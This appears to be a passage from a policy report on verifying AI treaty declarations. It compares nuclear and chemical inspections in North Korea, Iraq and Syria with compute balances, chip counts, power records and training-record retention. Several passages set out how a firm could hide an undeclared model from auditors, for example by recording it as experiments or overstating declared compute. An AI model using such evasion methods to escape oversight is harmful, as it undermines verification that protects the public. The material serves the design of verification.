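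Blix did not assume that every inconsistency was cheating. He told the Security Council that states often make mistakes in their reports, and that North Korea had cleared up some of the minor problems. He first asked for an informal visit to the two sites, which he thought would be less dramatic. When that failed, he requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, the first the IAEA had sought at an undeclared site. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June but still kept inspectors out of both sites.

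### The reactor core

The reactor itself still held good evidence. North Korea said the fuel inside was the reactor's first core. If that was true, the damaged rods were the only fuel from this reactor that it could have used to extract plutonium. If its operators had already replaced an entire core, they could have extracted the plutonium from all of the old one.

Rods that had been in the reactor since it started up would have absorbed many more neutrons than later replacements, so inspectors could tell whether the rods were original by measuring a selection of them. However, a rod's exposure also depends on its position, since neutrons are more plentiful in the middle of a core than at the edge. Inspectors therefore had to be there when the rods came out, to choose particular ones and keep them separate. The IAEA had explained this to North Korea in February 1993.

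According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement* (1994), North Korea gave notice on 19 April 1994 that it would soon refuel the reactor, and on 12 May it said it had already begun. The IAEA sent a team, which found that at the current pace the chance to secure the right rods would be gone within days. The IAEA then proposed three ways of unloading the fuel that would have preserved at least some of the evidence, and said there was no technical or safety reason to reject any of them. North Korea preferred its own method, which the IAEA rejected because it would not have shown whether the fuel was the first core.

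By early June, inspectors could no longer use the rods to check the reactor's history, and the IAEA called the situation "irreversible". Inspectors went on to guard the rods with seals and cameras.

North Korea left the IAEA that month, although its safeguards agreement stayed in force. It later froze its plutonium facilities under a deal with the United States. Inspectors stayed and could confirm that the plants were idle, but they learned nothing more about the past. In December 2002 North Korea disabled the seals and cameras. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* on that episode still describes the completeness and correctness of the 1992 declaration as unverified.

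### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to surrender them for destruction under international supervision. Kelley calls the inspection terms severe. Iraq had to accept unlimited inspections of any facility and let inspectors question anyone they chose. It had no say over the inspectors' nationality, their equipment or the length of their visits.

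Iraq declared part of its arsenal in April 1991 and denied having biological weapons. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had left out. In March 1992 it told inspectors that it had got rid of missiles and chemical munitions by itself, but it could not produce adequate records of what it had destroyed. Inspectors then had to work out what was left:

remaining stock = production + imports − use − supervised destruction − secret destruction

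Inspectors had witnessed the supervised destruction, so they could count what was destroyed. For the secret destruction, they had Iraq's statements, some fragments and a few documents. Any mistake in the other figures also changed the remainder, even if nobody was hiding anything.

Blix, who by then led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspections, gave the Security Council an example on 27 January 2003. Iraq had declared that its forces used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document listed 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. They might have been in storage, or the difference might have been an arithmetic error. Blix said that without evidence to the contrary, inspectors had to assume the bombs were unaccounted for.

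Iraq's account of its anthrax was even harder to verify. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and destroyed it all in 1991, but Blix told the Council he had seen no convincing evidence of the destruction. In February 2003 Iraq proposed technical tests at the places where it said it had poured out anthrax and ingredients of the nerve agent VX. Blix replied that his experts were not very hopeful that they could measure quantities poured into the ground years earlier. Such a test might show that somebody had dumped anthrax at a site, but inspectors could hardly use it to tell whether the amount was 8,500 litres or 6,000.

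Iraq's own statements were also unreliable. It admitted making biological agents only in July 1995, after inspectors had gathered evidence against it. In August Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then led inspectors to a farm where boxes held hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and admitted that Iraq had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. Kamel told his interviewers about secret programmes, which inspectors could follow up by asking for papers and equipment. He also said that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but inspectors had no comparable way to check this.

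The United States and Britain cited the missing quantities in their case for invading Iraq in March 2003. A US-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, then spent more than a year looking for the weapons. Its *Comprehensive Report*, dated 30 September 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible signs that production had resumed. The team did find a small number of old chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological stocks in 1991 and 1992. But although the team could go almost anywhere and question captured officials, it lacked the evidence to document that the biological stocks had been completely destroyed.

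Iraq had lied about its weapons for years, and the Survey Group concluded that Saddam had wanted Iran to think he might still have them. But by 2003 Iraq was essentially telling the truth when it said that it had no stockpile, and it could not have proved this even with perfect cooperation. An honest government that had destroyed weapons without witnesses and kept poor records would be in the same position, as would a firm that said it had deleted a model's weights.

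A treaty body could treat anything a party cannot account for as hidden. This would discourage secret destruction, but it would also punish parties for old clerical errors. If the body instead accepted every unproven claim of destruction, a party could hide a stock and claim to have destroyed it years ago. Witnessed destruction avoids both problems, but only for things that still exist when the witnesses arrive.

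### Syria's amended declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections. Syria declared a stockpile of 1,300 tons, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Unveils Plan to Eliminate Assad's Chemical Weapons* (2026). Nidal Sheikhani, who runs a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks, puts it at around 1,200 tons.

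Destroying what Syria declared went fairly well. The OPCW's director-general reports in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) that inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. All the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have also been destroyed.

But Syria had amended its declaration 20 times by October 2024, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), acknowledging parts of the programme it had not previously disclosed. OPCW staff had by then listed 26 unresolved issues, and by May 2026 they had settled only seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared, or that nobody had verified.

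Some of the doubts came from laboratory results. One sample that inspectors took at Barzah contained a chemical that could be a breakdown product of a Schedule 1 chemical, the convention's most tightly controlled category. Two years later, Syria had still not given the OPCW an adequate explanation, according to Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020).

In March 2017, three years after Syria's declared chemical weapons were destroyed, the town of Ltamenah was attacked with sarin and other chemical weapons. The OPCW attributed the attacks to Syrian government forces. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria had either kept some sarin off its declaration or started making it again. Either would have violated the convention, but only the first would mean that the original declaration was incomplete,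 and the attacks alone could not show which had happened. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it held and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 it lost its OPCW voting rights.

### What inspectors found after the government fell

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors invited OPCW inspectors into Syria. The OPCW soon concluded that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. Rozei (2025), in *OPCW Says More Than 100 Chemical Sites Remain in Syria*, notes that this was far more than earlier estimates.

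By late May 2026, OPCW teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. They judged that Syria might have to declare at least four of the sites. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agent. That month, a team in the coastal and central areas found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

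Syria amended its declaration again in June. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that Syria had added a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction in Syria they had verified since 2014.

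Syria had also handed over about 100,000 documents by October, according to Sheikhani, cited in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). The documents cover how the old government made, stored and moved chemical agents, and who ordered their use. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said on 24 November that her staff had that month identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

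It is too early to say how much Assad's government left out. The 42 bombs count as chemical weapons under the convention, but they were empty, so they do not help account for any missing sarin. At the Security Council in June, Britain called the finds further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world, while Russia objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly. In July, before a full account was available, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights in recognition of its progress. In 2021 the convention's members had made this conditional on Syria resolving every outstanding issue.

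*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts there will ever be "a 100-percent accurate declaration" of its chemical weapons. He partly blames Israel's airstrikes on chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. Israel wanted to keep the weapons from extremists, but nobody was there to count what the bombs destroyed. Syria's new government therefore has a problem like Iraq's, except that another country destroyed the weapons.

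Physical evidence has also gone missing. Syria told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but they later disappeared, and the Syrian army is investigating how.

### Would the same clues exist for AI models?

Six kinds of evidence exposed the gaps in these declarations, but some would be more useful than others for finding an AI model that a party trained before a treaty and left off its list.

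| Evidence | Where it exposed a gap | Would it exist for an old AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical samples | North Korea's plutonium and waste; Barzah | No close equivalent |
| Documents | Iraqi air force figures and farm archive; Syrian files | Yes, mostly as computer files |
| Defectors and former staff | Kamel; Syrian weapons experts | Yes |
| Intelligence | Satellite pictures of North Korean waste sites | For data centres, but rarely for the model itself |
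| Later use | Sarin in Syria in 2017 | Only if somebody runs the model and others notice |
| Change of government | Syria after 2024 | Possibly, but the files may be gone |

The lack of physical samples matters most for AI models. North Korea controlled the plant, the paperwork and the interviews, but it could not change the isotopes in its waste. A file of weights has no such residue. Inspectors in North Korea could also look for a thousand cubic metres of waste when they could not find a fist-sized lump of plutonium, but weights have no bulky by-product to look for. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

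Evidence like Blix's gloves might occasionally turn up for undeclared AI models. Suppose that a firm trained a declared model on the outputs of an undeclared one. The declared model could pick up peculiar behaviors that no other declared model explained, and an examiner might infer that a model was missing from the declaration. As with the plutonium, this would suggest that something else existed, but it would not show how capable the missing model was. This method also would not detect a model that the firm had never used to make another.

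People are probably the best remaining source. A large training run involves many engineers, as well as the staff who buy chips and run data centres, and any of them might talk. But perhaps only two or three people need to know about a fine-tuned version or a backup copy. Someone who knows of a hidden model can say where it is, but informants would be much less useful for clearing a firm of suspicion, because an employee who has never heard of a hidden model may just not have been told.

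Satellite images can show a data centre, and old ones could show when it was built, much as they revealed the lower storey of a building at Nyongbyon. They can't show which files the data centre holds. A spy agency could get strong proof that a model exists by hacking in and stealing the weights. But the agency's government might not want to reveal how it got them, and it would then have an undeclared copy itself.

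The change of government in Syria helped verification because bombs, barrels and boxes of paper had stayed where the old government left them. A departing government could, however, erase an AI model in minutes or take it out of the country on a drive. Many models also belong to private companies, whose records do not become available after an election. A bankruptcy, takeover or lawsuit would be more likely to reveal those records.

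If an undeclared model did something that no declared model could do, outsiders might notice. But as with the sarin used in the 2017 attacks, they would not know whether the party had left the model off its original list or trained it since.

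## Could past training runs be reconstructed from computing capacity?

Model weights fit on a portable drive, but training the largest models takes a building full of chips. Inspectors could therefore borrow Rich's approach from South Africa. They would work out how much computing a party's chips could have done, then compare that with the computing its records account for. A large gap might mean the party had left a training run off its declaration.

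### The compute balance

The calculation has two steps:

capacity = number of chips × maximum speed × time × utilisation

unexplained operations = capacity − declared training − declared experiments − declared inference − idle time

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a workload achieves. It is usually well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

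Suppose that a firm had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year. An H100 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. At 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 0.40 ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations

At 40% utilisation, the chips could have completed about twelve training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. If the true utilisation was 45%, they performed about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ more than at 40%. Underestimating utilisation by five percentage points could therefore hide a run of 10²⁶ operations.

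The table gives the firm an invented set of declarations and works out the balance for three levels of utilisation.

| Operations (× 10²⁶) | At 35% | At 40% | At 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10.9 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Declared training runs | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Declared experiments | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Declared inference | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Idle time (7% of the year) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | −1.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

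At 40% utilisation, the computing the firm declared nearly matches what its chips could have done. At 45%, the chips could have done enough extra computing to train an undeclared model, and at 35% they could not have done all the computing the firm declared. An inspector who knew only that utilisation was between 35% and 45% could not tell an honest firm from one with a hidden model.

This is still a tighter balance than the one for South Africa's uranium, where the uncertainty was about four-fifths of the declared stock and could have covered ten bombs. Here the uncertainty is an eighth of capacity, which could cover one run of 10²⁶ but not two. However, the example favours the method because it involves one firm, one year and one type of chip, and assumes that inspectors already know utilisation to within five percentage points. South Africa could also offer to have its tails measured again,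 because the cylinders were still there. Inspectors can only find out how hard a cluster of chips was working in March 2024 if somebody recorded it at the time.

### Counting the chips

The number of chips is probably the easiest input to establish. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records would give a fairly good world total, and customs records would show many of the exports. These records would still miss some chips. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, as Baker and colleagues note, which gives buyers there a reason to smuggle chips in and not disclose them.

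The most detailed plan for finding the chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments combine supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. These measures are meant to find the chips that exist when the agreement begins, so that monitors can watch them from then on. Calculating a compute balance also requires knowing who had the use of each chip in earlier years, including chips that the owner has since sold or scrapped.

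Who owns a chip is a poor guide to who uses it, because AI developers rent so much of their computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how that research group estimates the computing power available to five leading developers, separating what each one uses from what it owns. OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Rivals also rent to each other. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents part of its data centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Three developers might have used the same chip in one of those buildings within a year. To assign the chip's operations to the right developer, inspectors would need the data centre owner's rental records as well as the sales receipt.

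Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies and other businesses that have never released a notable model, but some of them have enough chips to train one or to rent to somebody who would. Inspectors would miss this capacity if they drew up balances only for the leading developers.

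The dates when chips started running matter almost as much as the number of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If installed capacity has grown at the same rate, around 60% of all the operations that AI chips have ever performed took place in the past twelve months. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on recent records, but small mistakes about dates would cause large errors in their estimates. New chips can wait months for a building or a power connection. If inspectors assumed that chips started running on delivery when they started three months later, they would overestimate capacity by about a quarter.

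Financial records offer another way to estimate capacity. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. To convert spending into operations, an outsider has to guess the price of computing. Epoch AI's researchers have elsewhere assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a chip of the H100's generation. If Anthropic had spent $10 billion renting H100s at those prices and run them at 40% utilisation, it would have performed between 4.7 × 10²⁷ and 9.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The difference between these estimates for a single quarter equals nearly fifty training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. An inspector with access to the contracts could estimate the total much more precisely, though Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and its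 bills cover more than chips.

Chip counts are most useful for clearing parties that have few chips. At 40% utilisation, a party would need about 8,000 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year. A country that can show it has never had more than 1,000, and has not rented any abroad, cannot have trained such a model in that time. Inspectors could conclude this without seeing any training logs. Chip counts cannot clear the countries and firms that would worry the other parties most, because those have enough chips for such a run.

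### Power and satellite images

Inspectors can check some of these figures against electricity records. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. If a firm says a data centre stood idle for a month, but the meter shows 70 megawatts throughout, somebody was probably using the chips. If the meter shows 30 megawatts, the chips cannot all have been working at full power, and inspectors can lower their estimate of capacity.

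But the meter cannot show what the chips were computing. Rich could learn something from the Y Plant's electricity use because driving gas through the plant served only to enrich uranium. A data centre can use the same power to train a declared model, train an undeclared one, or answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues give a similar reason for counting chips instead of electricity, which has too many other uses.

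Power is also an imprecise measure of the number of operations. A chip that is waiting for data still draws power, so two workloads with the same electricity bill can perform different amounts of useful arithmetic. Baker and colleagues list predicting the best achievable utilisation and the power that a given workload should draw on a given cluster as an unsolved research problem. Second-by-second measurements might help to identify training, because thousands of chips working on one model tend to compute and wait at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together. A monthly bill averages out these changes, and a firm would have had little reason to keep more detailed records for years.

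Parties cannot alter archived satellite images, so these are a good check on a claim that a data centre opened in 2026 and not 2024. The images also show how large the building is and how much cooling equipment it has, but this gives only a rough upper limit on the number of chips inside. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or roughly a tenfold increase in two years. A cluster that would have been among the largest in the world in mid-2024 therefore stands out less now. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their main methods, which seems about right for reconstructing past training runs as well.

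### What were the chips doing?

Utilisation is harder to establish than the number of chips because it depends on what the chips were doing, which is what inspectors are trying to find out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15–35% for ordinary training when converting operations into money, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside that range. For the 100,000-chip firm, the difference between 15% and 35% is about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or six large runs.

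The range is wider still for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the good attempts. Chips do less arithmetic per second here because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5–20% in the main text of their article and at 1–10% in the appendix. Either range could be reasonable for a given firm, but an inspector who applied both to a whole year of work would get very different answers.

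A chip's maximum speed also depends on how precisely it stores each number, because chips calculate faster at lower precision. For the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu use a maximum speed about 50% higher for training in an 8-bit format than in the usual 16-bit one. Inspectors would therefore have to know which format the firm used for each job to work out the maximum speed of its chips.

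The best published figures on how developers divide their computing also come from Denain and Wu. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated what the firms had spent on the final training runs of their released models, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Developer | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share on final training runs |
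|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 – mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These figures leave out inference, on which OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Adding this to the $5 billion for research and development suggests that about 7% of OpenAI's computing budget went to final training runs, 26% to inference and the remaining two-thirds to experiments and other research. The mix changes quickly, however. In a later analysis of whether AI companies can make a profit, Epoch AI assumed that about 40% of OpenAI's computing went to inference.

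These figures are all in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because jobs fail and engineers stop to fix them. Even company accounts can be incomplete. Z.ai's figure covers only the fees it paid to outside suppliers, although it also owns some equipment. Denain and Wu's estimate for MiniMax's released video generator, Hailuo 02, was that training had probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. Given that much uncertainty about a model anybody can use, outsiders have little chance of estimating the training cost of one they have never heard of.

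Compute spending outside final training runs is the largest item in the account and the easiest place to hide a model. Denain and Wu say it covers experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas, and "training models that are never released". A firm could therefore record an undeclared model as part of its experiments, and its compute account would still balance without a false total. Inspectors faced a similar problem with losses at the Y Plant, but they could ask chemists whether a loss was physically plausible, whereas there is no natural limit on how many experiments an AI laboratory might run or how many might fail.

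Developers have only recently begun to publish figures on how they use their computing capacity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate their computing, and includes estimates from inside the company. These estimates cover a single week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A baseline would need the same information for every week of several years.

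In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system of accounting in which each company would log every job, including who started it, the chips and hours it used, and the code and data involved. An outside auditor would then check the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that a simple version would be too easy to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to deceive the auditor. For the 100,000-chip firm, 6% is about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That error is just small enough for the auditor to detect a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations, but not one of 5 × 10²⁵. The method also depends on software that records each job as it happens, so it can cover only the period after a company installs the software.

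### The shrinking training run

The computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls every year as developers find better training methods, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing needed falls about sixfold a year. The paper placed many different tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test.

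The table shows what would happen to a 10²⁶ run if that rate continued. The last column gives the number of H100s that could finish the run in a year at 40% utilisation.

| Years later | Operations for the same result | Time on 100,000 H100s | H100s to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 8,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 1,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 20 hours | 220 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3 hours | 40 |

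After one year, the run takes up a little over 1% of the firm's annual capacity, far less than the uncertainty in utilisation. After two years, it would fit into a weekend. The last rows are speculative, since the past rate may not hold for three more years, and a party with worse methods than the leading laboratories would need more chips. But even in the first row or two, a balance with an error of 12% would not reliably detect the run. Chip counts also become less useful for ruling out training, the one thing they did well. A country with 1,300 chips could no longer show from its chip count alone that it had not trained such a model.

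World computing capacity is also growing. If it grows 2.5-fold a year while the computing needed for a given result falls sixfold, the training run inspectors would be looking for shrinks about fifteenfold a year as a share of that capacity.

Recent statements from Anthropic suggest that this has already gone further than most outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The largest models may have taken more than 10²⁶. According to a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without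 any single run above 10²⁶, even if it did not limit its own pace.

Even a careful estimate of training compute could be wrong by a factor of four. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training on the forum LessWrong, had estimated from prices and hardware that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he considered what would follow if the true figure was a quarter of that. To make the lower figure fit, he had to revise several assumptions together, including the number format, the utilisation and the size of the model.

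Such an error would distort a compute balance. If inspectors credited a declared model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations when it had used 0.75 × 10²⁶, they would wrongly account for 2.25 × 10²⁶ operations that the firm had used for something else, which could be enough to train two more models of 10²⁶ operations each. A firm with something to hide would therefore want to overstate the computation used to train its declared models, and the false figure would look believable because outsiders tend to guess high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but it doesn't have their data either.

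Lowering the threshold for declarations would bring more models within the rules, and honest developers would declare them, but undeclared runs would be harder to detect with the balance. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for 10²⁵. The 100,000-chip firm could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in three days. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same firm about seven hours. Such a limit might work where monitors watch the chips continuously, but no reconstruction from sales records and electricity bills could find seven missing hours in a past year.

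### Were older runs easier to find?

A defender of the method could reply that these examples use today's large clusters, while a baseline also covers earlier years, when developers had far fewer chips and the leading ones needed most of theirs for one big run. Suppose that in 2022 a firm had 20,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, each with a maximum speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% utilisation they could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. A run of 2 × 10²⁵, roughly what outsiders usually estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, would use a quarter of that. Misjudging utilisation by five percentage points would change the yearly total by about 10²⁵ operations, or half the run. The firm would struggle to hide such a run in the margin of error, and would have to disguise it as something else.

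The argument is right about the early years but not about later ones. By 2024, OpenAI was using only about a tenth of its research computing for final training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing for the final training run of GPT-5, its 2025 flagship, than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5, even as its annual spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. An inspector who searched the records for the largest block of chip time might therefore find GPT-4.5 and miss the more capable GPT-5.

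The old runs also matter least. If the sixfold rate had held for four years, matching that 2022 model would now take only about 1.5 × 10²² operations, which the 100,000-chip firm could perform in under seven minutes. Four years is a long time to extrapolate that rate, and a small modern model would probably not match every ability of the old one. Still, nobody would go to much trouble to hide a GPT-4-class model today. Looking for one might be worthwhile if a treaty required parties to list every model trained with more than a fixed number of operations, regardless of ability. If the treaty was aimed at dangerous models, inspectors would care most about the final year or so before it took effect, when clusters were largest and training was most efficient.

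### Can monitoring methods reach back?

Baker and colleagues have two goals, that declared uses of computing comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, and they split each into two checks. For declared uses, the verifier checks that the party did the computing it describes, then that the resulting model or output has the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the verifier checks that known data centres are not doing unreported work, then that there are no hidden data centres. They point out that a cheat will choose the check that is easiest to evade, so one weak check weakens the whole scheme.

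These checks support one another when the rules apply to future activity, but their reliability varies much more for the years before a treaty. Inspectors could search for hidden data centres fairly well, because the buildings and most of the chips would still be there. They could also test a declared model as long as the party still had it. They would have the most difficulty finding past unreported work in known data centres, which is what the compute balance is supposed to detect.

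Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to carry out their checks, and three of these rely on equipment. Security features inside the chips could record the work the chips do. Devices attached to network cables could intercept the data passing between chips. Sensors could measure total power use, which a verifier could compare with the declared jobs. Engineers might fit some of these devices to chips already in use, but the devices would record nothing from before their installation. The sensor-based approach also involves re-running parts of a declared computation to see whether the results match. This could work for an old training run if the developer had kept the necessary files, but it would only confirm a model that the developer had declared.

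The other three methods rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. They can provide evidence about past training, since employees remember what they did last year and agencies may have kept what they collected. They also need relatively little preparation, which matters if a treaty has to set a baseline soon after it takes effect. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective these methods would be, because that depends on how many people took part in the cheating and how loyal they are. A hidden run that took five days on a shared cluster would probably involve fewer people than one that took months, and some of them might have thought it was a routine experiment.

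A rough compute balance could make the interviews more useful. Rich looked most closely at the periods when the Y Plant's output had fluctuated, and inspectors at an AI firm could likewise start with the months when its chips drew the most power relative to the work recorded. They could then separately ask the engineers who had been on duty what the cluster was doing.

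## Would the surviving records of past training stand up to an audit?

Inspectors who ask an engineer what a cluster was doing on a particular night need records from that time to check the answer against. Large training runs leave many such records. If a developer has declared a run and kept the right files, inspectors can repeat parts of the training and check that they get the same weights. Those files are much weaker evidence that no other run took place.

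### What a training run leaves behind

On a large cluster, a job scheduler assigns jobs to chips and logs who submitted each job, when it ran and how many chips it used. The training program records the model's loss, a measure of its errors, every few steps and saves checkpoints at intervals. The staff edit code, assemble datasets, test the model, pay bills and message each other when something breaks.

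| Record | Main holder | Likely lifetime | Copy outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Developer or data centre owner | Months to years, until somebody clears the database | Partial: a cloud provider knows which chips a customer rented, and when |
| Loss curves | Developer | Years, because the files are tiny | Sometimes, with a company that hosts tracking software |
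| Checkpoints | Developer | Years for the final one, days or weeks for most others | Rarely, unless the developer publishes them |
| Code history | Developer | Life of the project | Sometimes, with a code-hosting company or on old laptops |
| Dataset versions | Developer | Varies widely | Partial: suppliers know what data they sold |
| Cloud and electricity bills | Buyer and seller | Several years, for tax and audit | Yes: provider, utility, financial auditor |
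| Evaluation results | Developer | Years, for comparison with later models | Only for models that outside testers examined |
| Messages | Developer | Weeks to years, depending on deletion settings | Sometimes, with the messaging company or outside recipients |
| Staff memory | Present and former staff | Years, with fading detail | Yes: people who have left |

The lifetimes are rough estimates because leading developers publish very little about how long they keep internal files. The evidence on checkpoints is slightly better. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that developers routinely save them during large runs. But most checkpoints have no use once the run is over.

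Checkpoints also take up a lot of space. To resume training from one, engineers need both the weights and the internal state of the optimiser, the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight. Together these commonly take about 14 bytes per parameter, so one such checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is about 14 terabytes, and a thousand are 14 petabytes. A firm that did not expect an inspection would have good reason to delete nearly all of them.

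The records that last longest tend to be the least detailed. A cloud bill may survive for years, but it shows only that somebody paid for chip time. The job log that would show what the chips were doing could be gone much sooner.

Most copies of training records held outside the developer exist only if the developer used another company's services. A firm that rents its chips leaves a second set of records with its cloud provider, while a company like Google, which runs its own data centres and writes much of its own software, leaves fewer records with outsiders. In a secret state programme, the cloud provider, the utility and the auditor might all answer to the same government, so their copies would not be independent.

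### What the law requires developers to keep

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the nearest thing Europe has to a retention rule. The text reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to document each model they put on the market and to keep earlier versions of that documentation until ten years after the model's release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the documentation covers datasets, computing and energy use, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see it.

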